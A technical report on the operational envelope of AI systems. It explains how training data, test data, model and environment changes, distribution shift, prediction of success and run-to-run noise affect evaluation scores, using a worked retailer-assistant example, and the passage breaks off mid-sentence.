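# What changes the operational envelope of an AI system: training data, test data, model and environment

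## What an operational envelope is and what can change it

The operational envelope of an AI system is the set of conditions under which people can predict from earlier tests that the system will work well enough. The idea comes from aviation. It matters for AI because a system that passes its tests can perform worse later for several unrelated reasons.

Suppose a retailer uses an assistant built on a language model to handle customers' messages. The assistant files each message under billing, delivery, returns or technical faults, then looks up the order and writes an answer. Before launch, the retailer's testers run it on a set of messages with known right answers, and it gets 90% right. Some months later they test it again, and it gets 78%.

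The gap could have several causes. The model's vendor may have replaced the model, or trained it further on old conversations that contained mistakes. The testers may have written a harder set of messages or switched to a stricter grading program. The retailer may have reworded the assistant's instructions, moved its order database, changed its returns policy or attracted a different kind of customer. Some of the gap may also be luck, because the same assistant can score differently on two runs with nothing changed. Different causes need different repairs, since retraining the model does not correct a faulty answer key.

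Stating an envelope requires a list of conditions, a level of performance and a measure of the prediction's accuracy. For the assistant, we might state that at least 90% of its answers will be right on English-language messages about recent orders, with its present instructions and database, and that forecasts of its success will be off by no more than a stated amount. The tests' predictive power is the accuracy of such forecasts, either case by case or on average.

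An average score is not enough to determine a system's operational envelope. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023) describes six imaginary self-driving cars that all have the same average score, 62.5%. Car A's results depend on how winding the road is, and car B's depend on the fog. For cars E and F, no simple rule based on those two variables separates good trips from bad ones. Car A's owner can therefore check the route before a trip and leave the car at home if it is likely to perform badly, while car F's owner knows only the average.

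### From the flight envelope to the validity envelope

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds and altitudes at which the design can fly. In flight-test programmes, the term means only the part of that range that pilots have already flown successfully.

The car industry developed a related idea, the operational design domain (ODD), for automated driving. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes a definition of the ODD as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including weather, geography, time of day and type of road. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has since extended the concept to any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026).

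An operational design domain (ODD) is a design decision, and engineers can write one before they have tested anything. Zhou and colleagues define a "validity envelope" as "the conditions under which operation is predicted to be valid". More precisely, it is the largest part of a system's range of situations in which expected performance stays above one threshold and the error of the prediction stays below another. "Operational envelope" has that predictive meaning here.

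The conditions a system is designed for can differ from those it operates in. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a machine-learning component for take-off, specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the limit might need to be Mach 0.5 in real operation. The designers also have too few take-off records from below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level, a narrower range than the specification covers.

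Kaakai and colleagues also use the term "novelty" for data that fit the description of a domain but would fall outside it if the description included one more parameter. The message assistant could easily receive such data. If its testers described their messages by topic and length, a short question about a return, written half in Spanish and half in English, would fit the description even though nobody had tested anything like it.

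For general-purpose systems, the list of parameters may be open-ended. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the risks of such models are intractable to evaluate without a defined envelope, because the models have too many possible applications. Khlaaf proposes assessing one intended use at a time, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than "vehicles" in general. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about AI agents, which are systems that act through tools. These agents may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that no designer listed.

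Christensen and colleagues propose to work backwards and derive the domain from recorded data. Each recorded operating condition becomes an anchor point *i*, with an affinity αᵢ(x) that falls from 1 towards 0 as a new condition x moves away from it. The method combines them as

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

and counts x as inside the domain when α(x) reaches a set threshold. Where someone has recorded conditions known to lie outside, the method shrinks the nearby affinities until those points fall below the threshold. Christensen and colleagues checked this on synthetic benchmarks and one aviation case, where conditions are numbers such as altitude and speed. Customers' messages have no such obvious coordinates. And a high α(x) means only that a condition resembles the accepted ones, which is weaker than a forecast that the system will succeed there.

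The term "envelope" has no standard meaning. Khlaaf uses both "operational envelope" and "safety envelope" for what an ODD describes. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* uses "safety envelope testing" for tests at and beyond an ODD's boundaries. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) defines a "competence envelope" within which a system's predictions must be reliable and the accompanying explanations must be faithful to the model's computation. A system could therefore be inside its validity envelope but outside its competence envelope.

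### The four sources of change

Apart from chance, every possible explanation for the assistant's fall from 90% to 78% belongs to one of four sources. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples.

| Source | What it covers | A possible change in the message assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Everything that shaped the weights, including fine-tuning data and feedback | The vendor fine-tunes the model on last year's conversations |
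| Test data | The test items, their reference answers, and the rule, program or judge that scores responses | A stricter grading program replaces the old one |
| Model | The weights and the code that turns an input into an output | The vendor runs the same weights with coarser arithmetic |
| Environment | Everything else the model meets in use: instructions, tools, computing resources, users and the world its inputs come from | The retailer rewrites the instructions, or customers start asking about a new product |

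Some items could go in more than one row. Numerical precision (how many digits the hardware uses to store weights and calculate) counts as part of the model, and so does the rule for selecting tokens. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the rule then picks one. Changing either the precision or the rule can change the output even if the input and the weights stay the same.

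The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, is part of the environment because it is text the model reads. The environment also includes the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, manages its context and tools, and collects its answers. Changes in computing resources can count as changes to either the environment or the model. An overloaded server that cuts answers short changes the environment, while a server that rounds numbers differently changes the model.

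The scorer belongs with the test data because replacing it can change the score without changing any responses. The retailer's help pages are training data if the vendor trained the model on them and part of the environment if the assistant looks them up while answering, so the same page can be both.

Other authors use different categories. Khlaaf's classification puts training data, test data and live inputs under "Data", and source code under "Model". Kaakai and colleagues follow an aviation convention in which an "ML constituent" includes the model and the data processing before and after it. They would therefore group a program that strips signatures from customers' emails with the model, whereas this report treats it as part of the harness. Zhou and colleagues divide an AI "ecosystem" into problem instances, systems and users. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2024) uses "environmental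 factors" for changes in law, policy and social behaviour around a project. Two investigators could therefore agree about why the assistant got worse, but one could report a data problem and the other an environmental one.

### Where each source acts

Training data affect a running system only by changing the model's weights. If the vendor adds ten thousand conversations to its archive, the assistant will answer exactly as before until someone trains on them and deploys the result. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) notes that retraining produces a newer version of the model, which needs its own evaluation. Some systems update their weights continuously while in use, which the report calls "particularly vexing for testing" because the thing under test keeps changing.

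New training data can affect the operational envelope only by changing the model, so "the training data changed" and "the model changed" can both explain the same change in the envelope. A model can also change for other reasons, such as lower-precision arithmetic. Someone who discovers that the vendor swapped the model in June still has to find out what was different about the new one.

Changing the test data changes a system's measured performance but not the system itself. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) describes the error rate on a test set as an estimate of the error rate over everything the system will encounter, which nobody can compute directly. A test set with too little variety biases the estimate in an unknown direction, and one with too few items makes the estimate vary widely from one test set to the next.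 When two tests disagree, the earlier figure may be the wrong one. If the launch test left out the awkward messages, the assistant's true performance was never 90%, and the second test corrected the first.

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) proposes that developers specify a distribution for the test data based on the conditions of intended use, and collect items to match it. Usually, training and test sets have much the same distribution, and developers often assume that real use will resemble both.

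The environment can change while the model stays the same. Suppose the order database starts returning dates with the day before the month. The assistant now reads 4 October as 10 April and tells customers that their parcels arrived in April. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that an agent's tools, memory and external services can all change independently of the base model. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, an agent's "effective envelope shifts" as the surrounding software, data and user behaviour drift. A test result for such a system can therefore go out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

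Several of these changes may happen in the same month. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists rapid configuration changes and the complex dependence of outputs on training data among the factors that make it hard to generalise from particular tests.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Changes in what customers send, and in what counts as a right answer, have names of their own. Write X for a message and Y for its correct label, which may be a category or the right reply. P(X) is how often each message occurs, P(Y) is how often each label occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the message. The joint distribution of messages and labels splits in two ways:

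P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y).

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The mix of inputs is different, but each input still has the same right answer. Say the assistant gets 94% of single-question messages right and 54% of messages that contain several questions. At launch, nine messages in ten contain a single question, so the overall score is 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 54 = 90%. The retailer then replaces its chat box with an email form, and customers start sending several questions at once. When only six messages in ten contain a single question, the score is 0.6 × 94 + 0.4 × 54 = 78%. The drop comes entirely from the change in mix, because the assistant's accuracy on each type of message is the same as before.

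A change in users' habits can affect the reliability of some models more than others. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the reliability of two models while varying the weight on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, RACE-H and BoolQ. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose accuracy differed widely between the benchmarks, depended strongly on the weights, while the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed fairly stable. The weights stood in for users' habits, so the study shows how much a change of users could matter, but it did not measure how much users actually changed.

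In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a faulty batch of shoes raises the share of messages about returns from 10% to 30%, but the wording of a typical returns message doesn't change. Label shift can also change the best guess for an ambiguous message. Suppose "Where is my money?" is equally common in returns and billing messages and never occurs in other categories. When returns and billing each make up 10% of messages, the chance that this message concerns a return is one half. When returns rise to 30% and billing stays at 10%, the chance is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or three quarters. P(Y|X) therefore changes too, but this is still label shift because P(X|Y) stays the same.

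Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and right answers. For example, suppose the retailer cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14. If a customer asks whether she can send back shoes she bought three weeks ago, the right answer changes from "yes" to "no". An assistant that answers as it did at launch is now wrong, but its answer will still be scored as correct if the test set has the old reference answers.

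Practitioners often speak of "drift" instead. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) defines concept drift as a change in the relation between inputs and output, and data drift as operational inputs departing from those in the training data. The training data is a suitable baseline for deciding whether to retrain, but the retailer's question requires comparing the messages in the launch test with later ones. If the launch test was representative, the effect of any gap between the training data and customers' messages at that time was already reflected in the 90% score, so that gap cannot explain a further fall.

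The three terms describe a difference between any two sets of data, so they do not show where the difference came from. If customers begin to send longer messages, the covariate shift is in the environment. If testers write longer messages while customers' messages stay the same length, the shift is in the test data, and the same fall in the score is not evidence that customers are receiving worse service.

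## How well past tests predict later behaviour

The retailer cannot tell from a launch score of 90% whether the assistant will answer the next message correctly. Predicting this is a separate problem, which *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls the "alt problem", as opposed to the "base problem" of performing the task itself. A predictor for the alt problem takes features of a case, such as a message's length and the number of questions in it, and estimates the probability of success.

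Even a very simple system's mistakes can be hard to predict. If the assistant filed every message under billing, anyone could predict its output. But to predict which messages it would file correctly, they would have to work out which ones were really about billing, which is the assistant's original task.

### Measuring predictability

For cars A and B of the six imaginary self-driving cars, people can forecast trips well from a single variable, using a logistic function (an S-shaped curve that converts a number into a probability). For cars C and D, they need both variables, how winding the road is and how foggy it is. For cars E and F, a logistic function of both variables still forecasts badly, though a more elaborate function might reveal a pattern. A car's predictability therefore depends partly on which predictors people can use.

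*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines unpredictability as the lowest expected loss that any predictor in a given family can reach. When earlier cases have no effect on later ones, the definition is

Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(i, s, u), v ) ].

Here, i is the problem instance (a trip or a message), s is the system and u is the user. The outcome v is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and p̂(i, s, u) is the probability of success that the predictor p̂ assigns. F_b is the family of predictors allowed by a budget b, which may limit their data, computing time or size. S is the loss, a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome, and E is the average over the cases that occur.

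A common choice for S is the Brier loss, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. A forecast of 0.7 has a loss of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the system succeeds and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. If the system succeeds in 70% of such cases, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Any other forecast would have a higher expected loss, so the 0.21 is due to chance rather than a fault in the predictor.

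A system that always fails has an unpredictability of zero, because a predictor that always forecasts failure is never wrong. Low unpredictability is therefore not enough to make a system worth using, which is why the validity envelope also has a threshold for performance. In symbols, the envelope is the largest subset D of the cases for which

average of p̂ over D ≥ ω, and average of S(p̂, v) over D ≤ σ.

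Here ω is the lowest acceptable rate of expected success and σ is the highest acceptable prediction loss.

### Falling scores and failing predictions

Suppose a predictor for the message assistant sorts messages into easy and hard. It forecasts a 0.95 probability of success on easy messages and 0.60 on hard ones, and both figures are right at launch. The table shows the launch and three later situations. "Excess loss" is the average Brier loss above that of the best possible forecasts.

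| Situation | Easy/hard mix | True success, easy/hard | Actual average | Forecast average | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 50/50 | 0.95 / 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0 |
| More hard messages | 20/80 | 0.95 / 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Worse on hard messages | 50/50 | 0.95 / 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.775 | 0.02 |
| Worse on easy, better on hard | 50/50 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.04 |

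When the mix changes to 20/80, the average falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67. This is covariate shift, and every case-level forecast is still right. Anyone who knows the new mix can calculate the new average without running another test.

When true success on hard messages falls to 0.40, the average drops to almost the same figure, 0.675, but now the predictor is wrong. For a forecast p̂ and a true success rate q, the expected Brier loss is

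q(1 − q) + (p̂ − q)².

The first term is the loss due to chance, and the second is the extra loss due to a wrong forecast. On hard messages the loss was 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 at launch. It is now 0.40 × 0.60 + (0.60 − 0.40)² = 0.28. Someone who looked only at the two falling averages could not tell these situations apart. In the last row the average has not changed, but the predictor is off by 0.20 on every message.

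In the second row, the average Brier loss rises from 0.144 to 0.202 even though the forecasts are as good as before, because results on hard messages are closer to 50–50 and so harder to predict. To find out whether old tests still predict behaviour, testers should compare forecasts with results separately for easy and hard messages.

Because the envelope formula uses an average, it can include cases that the assistant often gets wrong. In the same example, with ω = 0.75 and σ = 0.15, all the launch messages fall inside the envelope because the easy ones raise the average, even though the assistant gets hard ones right only 60% of the time. Out of every 100 messages in the 20/80 mix, the envelope can hold all 20 easy ones but only 22 of the 80 hard ones, and the predictor has no basis for choosing which 22. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also describes a rule that avoids this by accepting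 a case only if its own forecast reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the retailer would let the assistant handle the easy messages and send all the hard ones to staff.

### Where the forecasts come from

People can predict whether a system will succeed from their own experience of it, though their predictions may be inaccurate. Some systems can estimate their own chance of being right. It is also possible to train a separate model, called an assessor, to predict success from records of the system's earlier successes and failures.

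*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports a comparison of a model's own confidence with an assessor's forecasts on data wrangling, the job of turning text, forms and spreadsheets into a consistent format. The comparison used four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. For the largest, the model's own confidence gave a Brier loss of 0.096 and the assessor's forecasts gave 0.125, so the self-estimates were somewhat better. However, a self-estimate is available only after the model has run. The assessor needs only the features of the task and the model, so it can reject a case beforehand. Rejecting every case to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. This raised the share of correct answers among the accepted cases from 55.2% to 69.2%.

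A second example comes from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents navigate a simulated arena to reach rewards. Forecasting every attempt from the overall success rate gave a Brier loss of 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate reduced it to 0.176, and adding the reward's size, distance and position reduced it to 0.154. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing which agent was competing. Some agents were also less predictable than others. Sparklemotion succeeded more often than Juohmaru, but its results were much harder to predict.

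### Predicting from the demands of a task

Distance to a reward helps predict how a system will behave in an arena, but not how it will answer a legal question. Predicting the behaviour of a general-purpose model requires features that apply to any task, because its average score on one test may be a poor predictor of its average on another. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and 13.3% on another set, OlymMATH Hard, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning.

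Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, rate each test item on 18 scales that measure its demands. Eleven scales cover capabilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need for it. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5+. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, or one in ten at level 2 and one in ten thousand at level 5. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

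OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks (published test sets), using a written rubric for each scale with three examples per level. Five of the researchers checked a sample of 50 items per scale. Three of them rated each item, and they met to settle the larger disagreements. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 count as good. The checkers belonged to the team that developed the method, so other people might agree with GPT-4o less often.

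The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the items. For each language model, they trained a random forest, a predictor that averages the outputs of many decision trees. It used an item's 18 ratings and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess to predict the probability that that language model would succeed.

Two measures show how good the forecasts were. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. The calibration error is the average gap between forecast and actual success rates across ten bands of forecasts.

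| Items to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New items from tasks in the training set | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Items from tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Items from whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. A forecaster who knew only a model's average score would give every item the same probability and get an AUROC of 0.5. The demand ratings therefore contain a lot of information that the average lacks, even for unfamiliar benchmarks. But an AUROC of 0.75 means the predictor ranks the success below the failure in about a quarter of all pairs of one success and one failure.

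The team compared this method with a version of Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B they had fine-tuned to predict success from the text of each question. That predictor matched the random forest's AUROC of 0.84 on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and it did much worse on new benchmarks. In the study's preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) suggest that predictors built on raw text are more prone to learn features that correlate with success on the training tasks but not elsewhere.

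The preprint also shows that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, became harder to predict on new benchmarks. AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The researchers think the general decline is probably because the 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands uncovered and contain few items hard enough to make the best models fail. The shortage of hard items would be a bigger problem for any model stronger than the best one in the study, a December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. The researchers expect broader coverage to restore the accuracy seen on familiar tasks, but they have not yet shown this.

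The scales also help testers distinguish a change in the test from a change in the system. On items where knowledge of natural science was the main demand, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 62%. Zhou and colleagues used its results at each level to estimate its ability at 4.3, the level at which it has an even chance of success. If testers repeated each of the 699 level-5 items 500 times, the average score would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level and the estimated ability would stay the same.

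The figures are probably optimistic for the retailer. Its replies to customers are often long and can be right in several ways, but the team left out tasks with long answers or several valid answers. The team also removed about 12% of the remaining items because two grading models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answers were right. The experiment varied only the items, and each random forest applies to one model under fixed settings. If the vendor replaced the model, someone would have to run the test items again and train a new predictor.

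### What behaviour in one setting leaves open

Better predictors and more test items cannot remove all the uncertainty about a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer could infer from unlimited records of an agent's decisions and their outcomes. They assume that the agent has an internal model of cause and effect, which the observer cannot see, and always picks the decision with the best expected result according to that model. They also assume "grounding", which means that the model is right about the effects of every decision in the original setting.

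One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients fall into five equally common types, but nobody records which type a patient is. Only two of the types naturally have blood pressure at a particular value. The AI moves to a clinic where a second drug sets everyone's blood pressure to that value. The records contain nothing about how the other three types respond to treatment at that pressure, so two internal models can make the same predictions for everything in the records and different ones for the clinic.

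| Setting | Patients who do well on A | Patients who do well on B |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting, either internal model | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| New clinic, first internal model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| New clinic, second internal model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

An AI with the first model would choose B at the new clinic and one with the second would choose A, even though both would have behaved identically in every earlier test.

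The records still narrow the possibilities. Write z for the blood pressure that the drug produces. The smallest advantage that B could have over A at the new clinic, across all internal models that fit the records, is

P(pressure z and good outcome on B) + P(pressure z and bad outcome on A) − 1.

In the example this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The same calculation for A gives −0.8. B could therefore be up to 0.4 worse than A or up to 0.8 better, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

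The result would be different if pressure z had been common in the original setting. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients on each treatment already had it, B worked for 80 of those 90, and A failed for 50 of them. B's smallest possible advantage would then be 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3. B would do better than A in every internal model that fits the records, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. Tests therefore support firmer predictions about a new setting when its conditions were already common in the old one.

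Records from several settings can narrow the range further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something about the patients has changed, and the nature of the change is unknown, the old records rule out nothing, however many there are. Data on the new patients can help, even without outcomes, but may not be enough. In one version of the example, the observer knows that the share of patients with high blood pressure has risen from 40% to 90%, but the bounds still leave both treatments possible.

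Real systems satisfy the assumptions only roughly, which usually makes prediction harder. If the AI's model of the original setting may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the lower bound for B drops from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI pursues a stand-in for the patient's health and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the bound drops to −1, the worst possible value. Prediction becomes easier if the observer knows which variables influence which others, because the observer can then rule out some internal models that fit the records.

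These are worst-case results, covering every internal model that fits the data, so they do not imply that forecasts about new settings will usually be wrong. The demand ratings worked fairly well on the 20 unfamiliar benchmarks because harder items tended to cause more failures there too, but a model's earlier results do not guarantee that this pattern will hold elsewhere. If every test message for the retailer's assistant came with a complete order record, the tests could not show whether the assistant would ask the customer for details or invent a delivery date when the record was missing.

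## How much results vary when nothing has changed

Some of the fall in the message assistant's score may be luck. The noise floor is the spread of results when testers run the same system repeatedly with nothing deliberately changed. The retailer should measure it before looking for the cause of a fall, because a fall no larger than the noise floor may be due to chance alone. If an engineer rewrites the assistant's instructions after a bad run and the score recovers, the engineer may blame the old instructions, but a second run with them might have gone just as well.

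Results vary by chance for several reasons. The model picks tokens partly at random, and the computer can round its calculations differently from one run to the next. An agent's early choices affect its later ones. And when testers draw a new sample of messages, the sample may be easier or harder than the last.

### Sampling and rounding

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each token. At high temperatures, the model picks unlikely tokens more often. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same input always produces the same output.

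Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a language model from Alibaba, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). They got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

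The differences begin with rounding, which can make a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, rounding removes each 4 and the total is 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. According to Thinking Machines, a language model's usual calculations depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. The assistant's answer to one customer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Engineers often attribute the changing order of addition to a chip's parallel cores, which finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines says the usual calculations do not depend on which core finishes first.

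The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition was the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Only the server's operator can apply the fix, so a retailer that rents its model from a vendor usually has to accept the variation.

A tiny rounding difference changes the output only when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that such near-ties are common in reasoning models. The researchers tested models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With numbers stored in a 16-bit format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had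 a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points. With a 32-bit format, its accuracy hardly varied.

### Branching in long agent runs

An agent reads the results of its earlier steps before choosing the next one, so a small difference near the start can change all the later steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from GitHub. An agent has to repair the code, and automated tests check the repair. The study covered three models, each in two scaffolds (harnesses that let a model run commands and edit files) and at two temperatures. It ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

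The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points across the twelve combinations. The table shows four of these combinations.

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8% and 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2% and 21.4% |
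| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4% and 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8% and 25.2% |

Across all twelve, the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. It exceeded 1.5 points for some agents even at temperature 0, and no agent varied less at temperature 0 than at its usual temperature. Temperature 0 therefore does not make results repeatable, though ten runs are too few to show that it makes them more variable. Someone who ran an agent once before a change and once after it could easily see a two-point gain by chance.

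Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug in Django, a web framework, then diverged slightly in wording at token 94. One run then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Runs of DeepSWE-preview in the nano-agent scaffold last for thousands of tokens, but they typically first differed at token 5 at the usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0.

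An overall score can be fairly stable even when results on individual tasks are not. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks on average. From the ten runs, Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that in five attempts it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. It would therefore solve 37.4% of tasks in some attempts but not others. A customer who gets a wrong answer one day and a right one the next may be using a system that hasn't changed.

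Shorter tasks can be much more repeatable. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 requests that each required the right tool calls with the right arguments. Over ten runs at temperature 0, the result changed on only one request for one model, three for another and four for the third. The retailer's assistant does both shorter and longer tasks, since it files messages and also looks up orders and writes replies, so it may need a separate noise floor for each. If a language model grades the replies, the grading adds variation too. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, regrading the same responses gave standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.95 points.

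Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores can also lower the scores, as the 11-point fall for DeepSWE-preview shows. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against it unless testers want to study the model at the lower temperature. Suppose that, at its usual temperature, a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature 0, it would always get the first right and the second wrong. The variation between runs would disappear, but its accuracy would differ more from question to question, so the score would depend more on which questions the testers chose.

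### The choice of test items

The usual measure of how much a score would vary from one sample of items to another is the standard error. If a system gets a proportion p of n independent items right, the standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For a score of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. It accounts for chance variation both in which items the testers drew and in the single run on each item. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

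When testers compare two scores, both of them vary. For two independent tests, the standard error of the difference is

√( 1.8² + 1.8² ) ≈ 2.5 points.

Two tests of an unchanged system, each with 500 new items, would therefore differ by more than 5 points about one time in twenty.

The retailer's assistant fell from 90% to 78%. If each test had 500 messages, the standard error of the difference is 2.3 points. The 12-point fall is more than five times that, so chance is a very poor explanation. If each test had only 50 messages, the standard error is 7.2 points, and an unchanged assistant would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

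The formula assumes the items are independent. Ten messages from one customer about the same lost parcel contain less information than ten messages from different customers, because an assistant that misreads one is likely to misread the others. Miller gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44, but allowing for the shared passages gave 1.34. Underestimates like this may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

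### The fixed test and the wider population

A score of 80% on a 500-item test can describe how well the system does on those items, or estimate how well it would do on all the items of that kind that the testers could have used. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

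The two need different standard errors. Write V_between for the variance between items in the system's chance of success, and V_within for the average variance between repeated attempts at the same item. With R runs of n items, the variance of the score is

( V_between + V_within / R ) / n

as an estimate of generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the first term drops out, because nobody is going to draw other items. Repeating the test shrinks only the second term, so no number of runs can remove the uncertainty about items that the test left out.

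DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% on 500 tasks in the R2E-Gym scaffold, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run. The standard deviation across its ten runs was 1.5 points. Variances add, so the choice of tasks accounts for about √(2.1² − 1.5²) ≈ 1.5 points as well. For this agent, roughly half of the variance came from rerunning it and half from the choice of tasks.

A score can look too certain or too uncertain if a tester confuses how much it would vary on new problems with how much it would vary on the same ones. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating one model's 495 results as independent observations typically gave a confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for those 99. With intervals suited to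 new problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of models ranked next to each other.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). They compared the usual averages with a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each question together. A simple version is

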